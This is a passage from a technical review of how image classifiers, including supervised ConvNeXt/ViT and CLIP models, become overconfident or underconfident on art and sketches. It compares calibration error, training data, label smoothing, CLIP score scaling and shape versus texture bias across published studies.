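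The supervised versions trained on the labelled images in ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, and then on ImageNet itself. Both classify 85.5% of ImageNet's validation photographs correctly. The CLIP versions trained on LAION-400M, which has 400 million captioned pictures from the web. They did not train on ImageNet's labels, and their accuracy on the same photographs is 66.3% (ConvNeXt) and 67.0% (ViT). The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE), computed with 15 bins.

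| Model | ECE on ImageNet photographs | ECE on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, supervised | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| ViT, supervised | 4.3% | 4.1% |
| ConvNeXt, CLIP | 8.5% | 14.1% |
| ViT, CLIP | 7.3% | 13.3% |

In the reliability diagrams, the CLIP models' accuracy is consistently below their confidence, on photographs as well as on art, and a large share of their answers falls in the highest confidence bin. The supervised models are underconfident on ImageNet-R, mainly when their confidence is low. Their ECE is 3% or 4%, so their mean confidence is close to their accuracy.

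On ImageNet-R, supervised and CLIP models of the same design differ by 9 to 11 points, while changing the design but not the training makes a difference of about one point. This comparison can't show which part of the training matters, because the supervised and CLIP models differ in their data, their objective and whether they trained on ImageNet's classes.

For the two smaller CLIP models, calibration error on photographs is already more than half as large as on ImageNet-R, so the change of style causes only part of the error. Vishniakov and colleagues also tested four larger CLIP models, trained on the two billion captioned pictures of LAION-2B. These models had an ECE of 1.7% to 3.1% on photographs and 8.0% to 9.8% on ImageNet-R. In all six CLIP models, ECE is about six or seven points higher on ImageNet-R than on photographs.

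Among the supervised models, by contrast, ECE rises from 2.1% to 7.3% in the smallest ConvNeXt, hardly changes in the medium-sized one and falls from 3.1% to 2.3% in the largest. A good result for one size is therefore weak evidence about another, even within the same family.

### Architecture or training data?

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* identifies architecture as a likely cause of differences in calibration. The best-calibrated models included several recent designs without convolutions, such as vision transformers, and model size and the amount of pretraining did not fully explain their advantage. The study also found OpenAI's CLIP models to be well calibrated.

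Vishniakov and colleagues give two reasons why their results differ from the earlier study's. First, the earlier study compared transformers with older convolutional networks such as ResNet, while theirs used ConvNeXt, a modern one. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Always More Robust Than Convolutional Neural Networks?*, had already questioned whether transformers have a built-in advantage, and drew attention to how convolutional networks are pretrained and fine-tuned. Second, Vishniakov and colleagues used CLIP models from OpenCLIP, an open project that trains its own versions on different data from OpenAI's.

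There is good evidence that training data affect whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) compares 84 CLIP models with 127 models trained on ImageNet or similar collections. The next table shows results for one design, the large vision transformer ViT-L/14, trained on each of six datasets. The figures are averages over several test sets, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

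| Training data | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 68% | 17% |
| LAION-2B | 72% | 11% |
| MetaCLIP-400M | 76% | 9% |
| CommonPool-XL, filtered | 75% | 8% |
| DFN-2B | 78% | 7% |
| CommonPool-XL, unfiltered | 72% | 3% |

Accuracy doesn't explain these differences. The models trained on LAION-2B and on unfiltered CommonPool-XL are equally accurate, but one has almost four times the ECE of the other. Architecture again makes little difference. After training on LAION-2B, a ConvNeXt-B has an ECE of 12% and a ViT-B/16 has 13%.

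The same study helps settle the disagreement about CLIP. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 has 59% accuracy and an ECE of 5% or 6%, while the ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-400M has 61% accuracy and an ECE of 13%. Both learned from about 400 million captioned pictures, so most of the gap must come from the content of the data or some other detail of the training. The label "CLIP" is therefore too broad to predict calibration. Some CLIP models trained on only 80 million LAION pictures were much worse calibrated than ordinary ImageNet networks.

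More training data sometimes improves calibration. Moving from LAION-400M to LAION-2B lowered the large transformer's ECE from 17% to 11%, but the smaller ViT-B/16 stayed at 13%. On LAION-400M, the larger model was the worse calibrated of the two. The larger CLIP models that Vishniakov and colleagues tested had lower errors than the medium-sized ones, but they had also trained on more pictures, so the extra data may explain more of the difference than the extra size.

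Filtering CommonPool with an existing CLIP model, which picked out pictures with well-matched captions, raised accuracy. Unexpectedly, it also raised ECE, from 3% to 8% for the large transformer and from 6% to 11% for a smaller one trained on a smaller pool. Perhaps a model trained on few doubtful captions is less likely to learn moderate confidence. But filtering also leaves fewer pictures to train on, so the comparison can't show whether the change in captions raised ECE.

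Medical images give another reason to doubt that architecture determines whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Hekler and colleagues retrained several networks on photographs of skin lesions and then damaged the test images. ConvNeXt and BEiT had become better calibrated as damage increased on ImageNet, but on the skin images their ECE rose along with their errors, as in older networks. Hekler and colleagues conclude that the advantage on ImageNet came from training, particularly pretraining on large amounts of similar data.

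### Art in the training data

Another possible explanation is that some models learned more about art in training than others did. If about 14% of the images in LAION-400M are renditions, as in the LAION sample described earlier, the dataset contains some 56 million of them, more than 40 times the total number of images in ImageNet.

Familiarity with art probably helps accuracy. CLIP models were more accurate than the supervised ones on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, though not on most other shifted test sets. But their ECE on ImageNet-R was more than three times as high as that of the supervised models. This suggests that familiarity isn't enough for good calibration, because a model can learn to recognise a drawn guitar without learning how often such answers are right.

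Web collections may also contain some of the test pictures, since researchers gathered ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch from the web. Tu and colleagues cite reports by the developers of LAION and CLIP, who found only isolated cases in which such overlap affected accuracy. Even without copies of the test pictures, the style itself would still be familiar.

This limits what an operator can learn from a CLIP model's results on ImageNet-R. The results indicate how the model's confidence behaves on a style it has seen many times, but that confidence could be less reliable on a kind of picture it has never seen.

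### Training targets below 100%

Some training methods lower confidence directly. Label smoothing, for example, sets the cross-entropy target for the correct class below the usual 1. With a smoothing value of 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the target is 0.9001 for the correct class and 0.0001 for each of the others.

Suppose a network would learn the true chance of each class without smoothing. With smoothing, it learns 0.9 times that chance plus 0.0001, so its confidence is about a tenth too low. If it is 86.2% accurate on photographs, its mean confidence is about 77.6%, and it is underconfident by 8.6 points.

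Real networks fit their training images too closely, which raises their confidence on new images, so the effect of label smoothing can be smaller. Still, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* includes an experiment in which label smoothing made models underconfident. The ConvNeXt-B that Hekler and colleagues tested was 86.2% accurate and underconfident, with an ECE of 9.4%. That is close to the calculated figure, but it doesn't prove that label smoothing caused the underconfidence. Hekler and colleagues mention architecture, pretraining data, augmentation and regularisation (which includes label smoothing) as possible causes, but did not test them separately.

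The ConvNeXt-B of Vishniakov and colleagues had an ECE of only 2.5% on ImageNet's photographs, with an accuracy of 85.5%. Both networks had the same design and were trained in the same two stages, first on the larger ImageNet collection and then on the standard one. The two studies may have binned predictions differently, but this is unlikely to produce a seven-point gap in ECE. Different training recipes are a more likely cause.

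Image mixing could have a similar effect to label smoothing. The training program blends two pictures, or pastes part of one into the other, and mixes their labels in the same proportion. A picture that is 70% dog and 30% cat has a target of 0.7 for dog and 0.3 for cat. The network learns to give intermediate probabilities, which may also lower its confidence on unmixed pictures. This explanation is plausible for recent networks, whose developers often use image mixing, but none of these studies tested how it affects confidence on art.

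Shift tends to raise a network's confidence relative to its accuracy, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* also found, so a network that is less confident on photographs is less likely to become overconfident on art. If a network is underconfident by 8.6 points on photographs and a new style raises its confidence relative to accuracy by 6 points, it remains underconfident by 2.6. If the style adds 20 points, the network becomes overconfident by 11.4. Label smoothing lowers the network's confidence on photographs but does not help it recognise the drawings.

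Fine-tuning, or further training a finished model for a particular task, can also change a model's calibration. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* reports that fine-tuning CLIP models on ImageNet raised both accuracy and calibration error. An earlier version of the research, *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024), has "lower calibration error" instead. This is probably a slip, since the paragraph's heading describes a trade-off between calibration and classification.

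The higher ECE could reflect underconfidence as well as overconfidence. Some of the models may have become underconfident if their developers used label smoothing during fine-tuning. FLYP, which keeps training CLIP to match images with captions during fine-tuning, left models overconfident. Methods that learned only new prompts, such as CoOp and PromptSRC, kept calibration about as good as before.

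### The scale of CLIP's scores

Unlike an ordinary classifier, a CLIP model scores each class by comparing the picture with a caption the operator supplies, such as "a photo of a horse". The model turns the picture and every caption into lists of numbers and measures how similar the picture's list is to each caption's. It then multiplies these similarities by a scale factor, the inverse of the temperature, and puts the results through the softmax formula.

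The differences in similarity are small, so the scale factor has a large effect on confidence. Suppose a drawing has a similarity of 0.28 to the horse caption and 0.25 to the dog caption, and these are the only two classes. With a factor of 100, the scores are 28 and 25, and the confidence in "horse" is 0.95. With a factor of 50, the scores are 14 and 12.5, and the confidence is 0.82.

CLIP learns this factor while training to match each picture with its own caption among the many in the same batch. The learned factor may not suit a choice among 200 or 1,000 class names. If it is too high for that task, the model will tend to be overconfident at every level of confidence.

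Results on sketches fit this account. *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision–Language Models* (Tu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) tested CLIP and related models on four groups of ImageNet-Sketch classes.

| Group of classes | Mean ECE | Mean gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Entity13 | 15% | 15.2 points |
| Entity30 | 16% | 16.1 points |
| Living17 | 22% | 21.9 points |
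| Nonliving26 | 13% | 12.7 points |

The gap is almost equal to the ECE, so each model's errors must go almost entirely in one direction. A badly chosen scale factor would produce this pattern. Temperature scaling lowered the average ECE from 17% to 7%, which is further evidence that much of the problem comes from the scale. This does not show whether a correction fitted on photographs would also work on art.

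The scale and the training data may be parts of the same explanation. Different data could lead a model to learn a different scale, or could spread the similarities further apart at the same scale, and the comparisons between datasets do not distinguish these possibilities. The wording of the captions seems to matter less. Across seven sets of captions, ECE stayed between 5% and 7% for OpenAI's ViT-B/16 and between 8% and 10% for a CLIP model based on ResNet-50.

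### 200 or 1,000 candidate classes

Confidence and accuracy on ImageNet-R depend on whether a classifier chooses among only the dataset's 200 classes or all 1,000 ImageNet classes. This choice can change a network from overconfident to underconfident, or the reverse. In an invented example, a network classifies 100 drawings with a confidence of 0.5 in every answer.

- For 60 drawings, the correct class has a probability of 0.5 and the other permitted classes have 0.1 together. The excluded classes share the remaining 0.4.
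- For 40 drawings, an excluded class has 0.5, so the answer is wrong. The best permitted class, also wrong, has 0.2. The other permitted classes have 0.2 together, and the other excluded classes have 0.1.

| | 1,000 classes | 200 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the 60 drawings | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Confidence on the 40 drawings | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mean confidence | 50% | 70% |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
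| Direction of error | underconfident by 10 points | overconfident by 10 points |

Excluding classes can also correct some answers. If the highest-scoring permitted class were correct for 10 of the 40 drawings, accuracy would rise to 70% and equal the mean confidence. If it were correct for all 40, accuracy would be 100%, and the network would be underconfident by 30 points. So restricting the classes tends to raise confidence, but whether the network ends up overconfident or underconfident depends on how many answers the restriction corrects.

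Both *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* and *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision–Language Models* restrict ImageNet-R to its own classes. Vishniakov and colleagues don't state whether they did the same, so small differences between their figures and those of other studies are hard to interpret. The class list is less likely to explain the contrast within their own study if they scored all four models the same way.

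The class list probably isn't the main reason for the strong overconfidence of older networks either. ImageNet-Sketch avoids the problem because it covers all 1,000 classes, yet the four networks that Kim and Kwon tested had nearly the same ECE on it as on ImageNet-R. The list still affects the confidence of a model's answers, so an operator who removes irrelevant classes from a filter or adds captions to a CLIP model should check the threshold again.

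### What a model's training tells an operator

A long training run with cross-entropy alone, without label smoothing or image mixing, is a warning sign for overconfidence on art. Label smoothing makes underconfidence on photographs more likely. For a CLIP model, the training dataset is a better clue to calibration than the architecture, and training on LAION-400M suggests overconfidence. These are only tendencies, and an operator can guess less by comparing mean confidence with accuracy on labelled photographs, using the same class list as in deployment.

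Since a new style usually raises confidence relative to accuracy, a model that is already overconfident on photographs will probably be more so on art. A model that is underconfident on photographs will become overconfident on art only if the rise is larger than the initial gap between its accuracy and its confidence. The rise was about six points for the CLIP models on ImageNet-R, but probably 15 points or more for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-Sketch, so neither the training recipe nor results on photographs are enough to predict whether such a model will be overconfident on art.

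An operator needs labelled pictures in the new style to tell whether a model is overconfident or underconfident on it. With 200 pictures chosen at random, the margin of error on the gap between confidence and accuracy is about seven points either way, which is enough to detect overconfidence of 14 points, like that of the CLIP ConvNeXt. Detecting underconfidence of three points would take more than a thousand labelled pictures.

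## Which features of an image keep confidence high when the style changes?

Labelled pictures can show that a classifier is overconfident on art, but not which features keep its confidence high. The usual explanation is texture, the pattern of an object's surface, such as fur, scales or wrinkled skin. Painters replace texture with brushwork, and sketchers replace it with hatching or blank paper, but both usually keep the outline. A network that relies mainly on texture would lose its best clue and might mistake the brushwork for something else.

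Most studies of this idea record only the network's predicted class, so they can show that texture misleads a network but not how confident the network is when it is misled.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

Geirhos and colleagues ran the best-known test in 2018. They took 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as cat, car and bottle, and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin. Four networks trained on ImageNet classified all of these correctly. The researchers then used style transfer to make 1,280 pictures that combined the outline of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline with an elephant's skin, so that shape and texture belonged to different categories.

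People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and chose one of the 16 categories. The instructions did not favour shape or texture. The networks chose among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which Geirhos and colleagues mapped to the same 16 categories. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among the answers that match either cue:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

| | Shape bias |
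|---|---|
| People | 96% |
| AlexNet | 43% |
| GoogLeNet | 31% |
| ResNet-50 | 22% |
| VGG-16 | 17% |
| ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet | 81% |

The last row shows that a ResNet-50 can learn to classify mostly by shape. Training on photographs repainted in random styles, where texture no longer indicates the class, raised its shape bias from 22% to 81%, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.1% to 60.2%. A ResNet-50 trained on both kinds of image, and then again on ordinary photographs, reached 76.7%.

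Another experiment suggests why networks learn texture. Geirhos and colleagues tested a modified ResNet-50 that can use patterns within patches of 9 × 9 pixels but not longer-range arrangements. The right class was among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs. When they trained and tested it on stylized photographs, the figure was 10.0%. If tiny patches are enough to classify most photographs, training on photographs does little to make a network learn outlines.

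### Shape bias in newer models

The networks in that first test are now about a decade old, but newer training has not made ResNet-50 more human-like by this measure. Gavrikov and Keuper found a shape bias of 21% with the original training method and only 17% and 13% with two modern ones. A version trained on about 100 million additional unlabeled images also scored 21%. Among their 48 versions of ResNet-50, those with a higher shape bias tended to be less accurate on ordinary photographs.

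Other kinds of model rely more on shape. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that generative models, which learn to produce images, rely on shape much more than traditional convolutional networks do. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested three sizes each of OpenCLIP and DINOv2 models. On the 2018 pictures, all three DINOv2 models showed a statistically significant preference for shape, but only one OpenCLIP model did. On a new test that Kim and colleagues designed, all six models preferred shape.

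The two tests also give different results for the ordinary ResNet-50, whose preference for texture was 77% on the old test and 49% on the new one. The old test combines conflicting shape and texture cues in one picture. The new test shows the network pure shapes from ten classes, such as clocks and hourglasses, and pure textures from ten others, such as strawberries and brain coral, and checks how high the right class ranks among all 1,000. It therefore measures how well a network recognises each cue alone, which is closer to recognising a bare line drawing. A painting is more like the old test, because outline and brushwork appear together and can conflict.

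### How much the pictures affect the result

In the 2018 pictures, style transfer covered the background as well as the object, so elephant skin surrounds the cat. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) points out that in studies of children, the texture always stays inside the outline. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reports that removing the texture outside the outline raised one ResNet-50's shape bias from 21.4% to 66.3%. Also shrinking the object to half size raised it to 87.7%.

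So the same network can look strongly biased towards texture or towards shape. Many paintings resemble the original test pictures because their brushwork covers the background too. A pencil sketch on white paper is more like the masked version.

Shape bias also excludes the many answers that match neither cue. When Kim and colleagues tested convolutional networks with all 1,000 classes available, 4% of the answers matched the shape, 21% matched the texture, and the remaining three quarters matched neither. With a preselected set of classes, 20% matched the shape and 30% the texture. Going by these averages, the shape bias would be 16% with all classes and 40% with the shorter list. An operator looking for confident errors would also need to check the answers that match neither cue.

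People often can't identify the textures either. Kim and colleagues measured how well people agreed with one another, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and found 0.73 for the shapes but only 0.29 for the textures. Shape bias is a ratio, so it can also rise just because a network gets worse at recognising textures. As Kim and colleagues stored the numbers in ResNets with less precision, accuracy fell while shape bias on the old test rose.

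### Removing one feature at a time

The cue-conflict test shows which cue a network follows when two disagree, but not how much the network depends on each cue in ordinary recognition, as *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) explains. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) studied this dependence by weakening one feature at a time.

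They used 50 photographs for each of 16 categories, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with very high confidence. They cut each photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the tiles to disrupt the overall shape. Shuffling a finer 6 × 6 grid also broke up local shapes, such as an ear or a wheel. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but largely keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. The table shows how much of the original accuracy remained.

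| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP ViT | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no built-in texture bias. The CLIP model's results were very close to those of people. However, the comparison between shape and texture is uneven because, by their measurements, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also creates false edges between tiles. A stronger smoothing filter might have made texture look more important, but it would also have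 damaged the shapes.

The features a network relies on also depend on what the pictures show. In the same study, networks for medical images relied more on colour, and networks for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture. A style change that recolours a picture may do little harm to a network that recognises cats but could mislead one that examines tissue samples.

This experiment gives a little evidence about confidence, because Burgert and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if its category had a probability above 0.5. The results showed nearly the same pattern without that requirement, so the answers that stayed right after a feature was weakened seem to have mostly kept a probability above 0.5. The experiment does not show how confident the classifier was in the answers that became wrong.

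### Does a preference for shape help with art?

Some experiments suggest that networks that rely on shape classify images more accurately when the style changes. *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training* (2020) compares networks trained to favour shape with networks trained to favour texture. The shape-trained networks were more accurate on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, while the texture-trained networks were more accurate on collections of textures. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) also found that networks that prefer shape did better than ordinary ones on sketches and stylized photographs.

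The link between shape bias and accuracy weakens when more training methods are compared. Gavrikov and Keuper averaged accuracy over ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and Stylized-ImageNet. For most training methods, shape bias correlated only moderately with this average. But adversarially trained networks, which learn from photographs with tiny alterations designed to cause errors, did best at a shape bias of around 50% and worse on either side.

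Gavrikov and Keuper also looked at the scale of detail that networks use. They removed either the fine detail or the broad areas of light and dark from photographs and measured the remaining accuracy. Across all 48 networks, the ability to use broad areas did not meaningfully correlate with accuracy on art. The ability to use fine detail did correlate with it, but the gains levelled off or reversed beyond a certain point, and even the best network recognised only 9% of photographs from fine detail alone. A third measure, the range of detail sizes at which added noise disrupts recognition, correlated only weakly. They conclude that no single bias explains how well a network copes with new kinds of images, but they did not measure confidence.

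Chance differences between training runs make small improvements hard to trust. In *BiasBed*, Kalischek, Caye Daudt and colleagues (2022) repeatedly trained networks with several methods meant to reduce texture bias. On test sets designed to expose that bias, none of the methods beat ordinary training by a statistically significant margin. Accuracy varied widely between runs of the same method, and even between stages of a single run. A researcher who reports one run, or uses the test results to pick the best stage, could easily mistake this variation for a real improvement.

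### What networks learn from paintings and line drawings

Training a classifier on art is another way to study the features art shares with photographs. In *What Can Style Transfer and Paintings Do For Model Robustness?*, Lin, van Zuijlen and colleagues (2020) replaced some of a ResNet-18's training photographs with art, without changing the total number of pictures. They then measured its accuracy on photographs with noise, blur, bad weather and digital damage. The PACS sketches and DomainNet's quick drawings are sparse line drawings, while DomainNet's sketches have more shading and detail.

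| Training pictures | Accuracy, PACS | Accuracy, DomainNet |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 76.2% | 36.6% |
| Photographs and paintings | 79.4% | 39.0% |
| Photographs and detailed sketches | – | 37.6% |
| Photographs and sparse line drawings | 73.9% | 35.9% |

In a test of transfer from art to photographs, paintings helped most, detailed sketches helped a little and sparse drawings did harm. Lin and colleagues argue that painters depict the important parts of a scene realistically and simplify the rest, which encourages a network to attend to the object. Sparse drawings may leave out too much of what the network needs for photographs. The experiment does not show how a network trained on photographs would do on these pictures.

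On PACS, a network trained only on photographs correctly classified 82.6% of photographs from another source. Adding paintings to the training set raised this to 85.4%, but adding photographs artificially stylized after particular artists lowered it to 77.4%. Stylized photographs did help with noise, raising accuracy on noisy photographs of materials such as wood, glass and fabric from 43.7% to 61.9%. But when Lin and colleagues stripped the stylized photographs of very fine detail that people would hardly notice, accuracy was only 45.8%.

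Most of that gain therefore came from nearly invisible traces of the algorithm. On PACS, more of the gain remained after the same filtering, so this may not hold for every dataset, and the style-transfer method differed from the one used to make Stylized-ImageNet. Still, an improvement after training on stylized pictures does not by itself show that the network has learned to use shape.

### How one cue can produce a confident error

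Texture could keep confidence high because a classifier adds up evidence for each class. In training photographs, an elephant's outline and skin nearly always appear together. A network can learn to give the skin so much weight that skin texture alone is enough for a confident answer.

In an invented example, two networks choose among 1,000 classes, and each cue adds a fixed amount to the score of the class it indicates. All other classes score 0. In network A, the outline adds 4 and the texture adds 10. In network B, each adds 7.

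| Picture | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a cat | "cat", above 0.99 | "cat", above 0.99 |
| Cat's outline, elephant's texture | "elephant", 0.95 | "cat" and "elephant" tied at 0.34 |
| Cat's outline, no texture | "cat", 0.05 | "cat", 0.52 |

On photographs, both networks give the right class a score of 14, so they are indistinguishable. When the cues disagree, network B's confidence drops sharply, which would alert an operator. Network A's confidence hardly drops, because it gives the outline too little weight. So conflicting cues lower confidence much only if the network gives them similar weight.

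The example also suggests that missing texture is less dangerous than misleading texture. Network A has very low confidence when shown a bare outline, but it confidently misclassifies an image whose brushwork resembles elephant skin. Real networks combine cues in more complicated ways, and none of these studies tested this prediction directly.

A network may still hold information about an object's shape when texture decides its answer. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that simple classifiers trained on the inner layers of AlexNet and ResNet-50 could identify both the shape class and the texture class of images in which the two conflicted. Shape information was still substantial at the last convolutional layer but decreased after that. The network computes its confidence at the end, so the confidence may reflect little of the conflict that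 was detectable earlier.

In an example from Geirhos and colleagues, a ResNet-50 classified a picture of elephant skin as "Indian elephant" with confidence 0.81. When the skin filled a cat's outline, the confidence was 0.64. The next two classes were indri, a kind of lemur, with 0.26 and black swan with 0.10, which left at most about a thousandth for all the cat classes together. The outline lowered the network's confidence in "Indian elephant", but the probability went to other wrong answers. This is a single example, and other pictures may give different results.

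### Confident errors on sketches

At least one network probably had a mean confidence above 80% on ImageNet-Sketch, even though sketches have little texture and, going by the simple example, should get low confidence. The lines alone must sometimes be enough to produce a high score.

Wang and colleagues list 40 sketches that AlexNet got wrong and a retrained version got right. They retrained the network to make small added classifiers fail at predicting the object from single patches, which discourages it from relying on local patterns. They looked for classes that AlexNet repeatedly mistook for one particular other class, and the table shows some of these confusions.

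| Sketch | AlexNet's answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Car mirror | buckle | 0.43, 0.63, 0.89 |
| Afghan hound | mop | 0.20, 0.74, 0.82 |
| Cabbage | shower cap | 0.31, 0.39, 0.79 |
| Bull mastiff | shower cap | 0.23, 0.37, 0.77 |
| Stethoscope | hook | 0.37 to 0.59 (8 sketches) |
| Tricycle | safety pin | 0.12, 0.42, 0.49, 0.51 |
| Totem pole | envelope | 0.27 to 0.40 (4 sketches) |

Wang and colleagues suspect that AlexNet responded to the curve of the stethoscope, which looks like a hook, and to part of the tricycle's frame, which looks like a safety pin. Both features are pieces of outline, and only the hound's mop-like fur is clearly a texture. These examples therefore fit the finding that networks depend heavily on local shape at least as well as they fit texture bias.

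For these 40 sketches, confidence alone gives little indication of whether AlexNet or the retrained network is right. AlexNet's confidence in its wrong answers varies a lot, averaging 0.47, with 15 answers above 0.5 and three above 0.8. The retrained network's correct answers average 0.51. For 14 sketches, AlexNet's wrong answer had higher confidence than the retrained network's correct one. Wang and colleagues selected these sketches, so the figures don't describe sketches in general.

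Discouraging local patterns corrected only 1,617 of AlexNet's roughly 44,000 errors on the full test set, and the retrained network misclassified 1,098 sketches that AlexNet got right. Either most of AlexNet's errors have other causes, or the method removes only part of the reliance on local patterns. The method can also cause errors when a local pattern is useful. For example, the retrained network mistook three keyboards for crossword puzzles, though two of them had missing keys.

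### The same kind of error in photographs

Networks can also give one cue too much weight in ordinary photographs. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) looked through tens of thousands of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified while they were building the ImageNet-A test set. *Natural Adversarial Examples* concludes that networks overgeneralise, so metal may be enough for a network to predict "sundial", and thin radiating lines may be enough for "harvestman", a long-legged relative of spiders. Networks also misclassified tricycles as bicycles or circles, and digital clocks as keyboards or calculators.

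Backgrounds can have the same effect. Networks associated wood with nails, snow with shovels and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. Their answers for video frames of a swimming alligator included "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel", so the cue that determines the answer can change from frame to frame. These explanations are based on errors and on maps of the image regions that influenced the answer, which don't prove what caused each error.

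Hendrycks and colleagues tested colour more directly. A ResNet-50 labelled one photograph "banana" with high confidence, but when they changed only the colours, the model classified it correctly. That error therefore depended on colour, although the experiments with greyscale pictures suggest that colour matters little on average.

Artists use many of the same cues. A pen drawing can be full of thin radiating lines, and a painter may use yellow for something unrelated to bananas. Sketches usually have no background, which removes a source of error but also a clue that often helps with photographs.

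Training with stylized pictures to make a network less dependent on texture raised accuracy on the ImageNet-A photographs by only 0.13 percentage points, from 2.17%. Texture is thus one of several cues that can dominate an answer, and a network that relies on it less may give another cue too much weight.

### Texture bias and calibration

Few published results show how texture bias relates to calibration on art. The best evidence comes from *PixMix* (2021), which compares training methods for a ResNet-50 and reports both accuracy and calibration on ImageNet-R. It measures calibration error as the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. This gives large gaps more weight than ECE does, so the figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

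| Training method | Accuracy on ImageNet-R | Calibration error on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 36.2% | 19.7% |
| Adding stylized photographs | 41.5% | 16.2% |
| AutoAugment (automatically chosen alterations) | 38.1% | 12.6% |
| PixMix (blending in fractals and other abstract pictures) | 39.9% | 11.0% |
| Mixup (blending pairs of photographs and their labels) | 37.7% | 44.6% |
| CutMix (pasting part of one photograph into another) | 33.5% | 43.5% |

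Training on stylized photographs, the method that targets texture most directly, gave the highest accuracy but improved calibration only modestly. AutoAugment improved accuracy by about two points and calibration by twice as much as stylization did. If texture bias were the main cause of overconfidence on renditions, we would expect stylized training to be among the best methods for calibration too. But stylized training may have reduced texture bias only partly, because it also included ordinary photographs.

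On ImageNet-R, both Mixup and CutMix more than doubled the calibration error, even though training on mixed images might be expected to lower confidence. Because the networks got only 34% to 38% of answers right, calibration errors this large almost certainly mean overconfidence. The same networks were about as well calibrated as the ordinary one on clean photographs, and better calibrated on photographs with common kinds of damage. An operator who tested them only on those photographs would not have known how poorly calibrated they are on art.

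## How does a network come to give a wrong answer with high confidence?

A network computes its confidence from the feature vector, the numbers in its last layer before the class scores. An unfamiliar style can shorten this vector, which usually lowers confidence. It can also turn the vector towards the wrong class. If the vector turns but stays long, the network gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

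### Length and angle

The network has a list of weights for every class, with one weight per feature. The weighted sum that produces the score of class k can be written as

z(k) = |h| × |w(k)| × cos θ(k) + b(k)

Here |h| is the length of the feature vector (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers), |w(k)| is the length of the class's weight vector, and θ(k) is the angle between the two vectors. The cosine of θ(k) is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The constant b(k) is the same for every image.

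Suppose the constants are zero and a photograph of a horse scores 6 for horse, 2 for dog and 1 for house. Halving the vector's length halves every score, while turning the vector changes the scores relative to one another.

| Change to the feature vector | Horse | Dog | House | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 2 | 1 | horse | 0.98 |
| Half the length | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | horse | 0.82 |
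| A quarter of the length | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | horse | 0.60 |
| Turned partly towards "house" | 3.5 | 2 | 3.5 | tie | 0.45 |
| Turned fully towards "house" | 1 | 2 | 6 | house | 0.98 |

When the vector turns from the correct class towards a wrong one, confidence falls while the vector points between the two, then recovers once it points clearly at the wrong class. If the vector turns away from every class, its cosine with each class gets smaller and confidence falls. A confident error therefore requires the vector to point much more towards one wrong class than towards any other class.

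The effect of shortening the vector depends on the number of classes and the size of the scores. If one class scores 10 and 999 others score 0, the confidence is 0.96, and halving the vector's length lowers the confidence to 0.13. But if the horse photograph had started with scores of 12, 4 and 2, halving the length would still leave a confidence of 0.98.

### Shorter vectors on unfamiliar images

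*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that a network's outputs often drift towards a constant guess as its inputs become less familiar. For a classifier, this guess matches each class's share of the training data, which is the best prediction it could make without seeing the image. With 200 equally common classes, the guess gives each class a probability of 0.5%.

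Three of their image tests involved art. For two, they took a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes and tested it on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. For the third, they trained a ResNet-50 on product pictures from Office-Home, a collection of images of office and household objects, and tested it on the collection's photographs, clip art and artworks.

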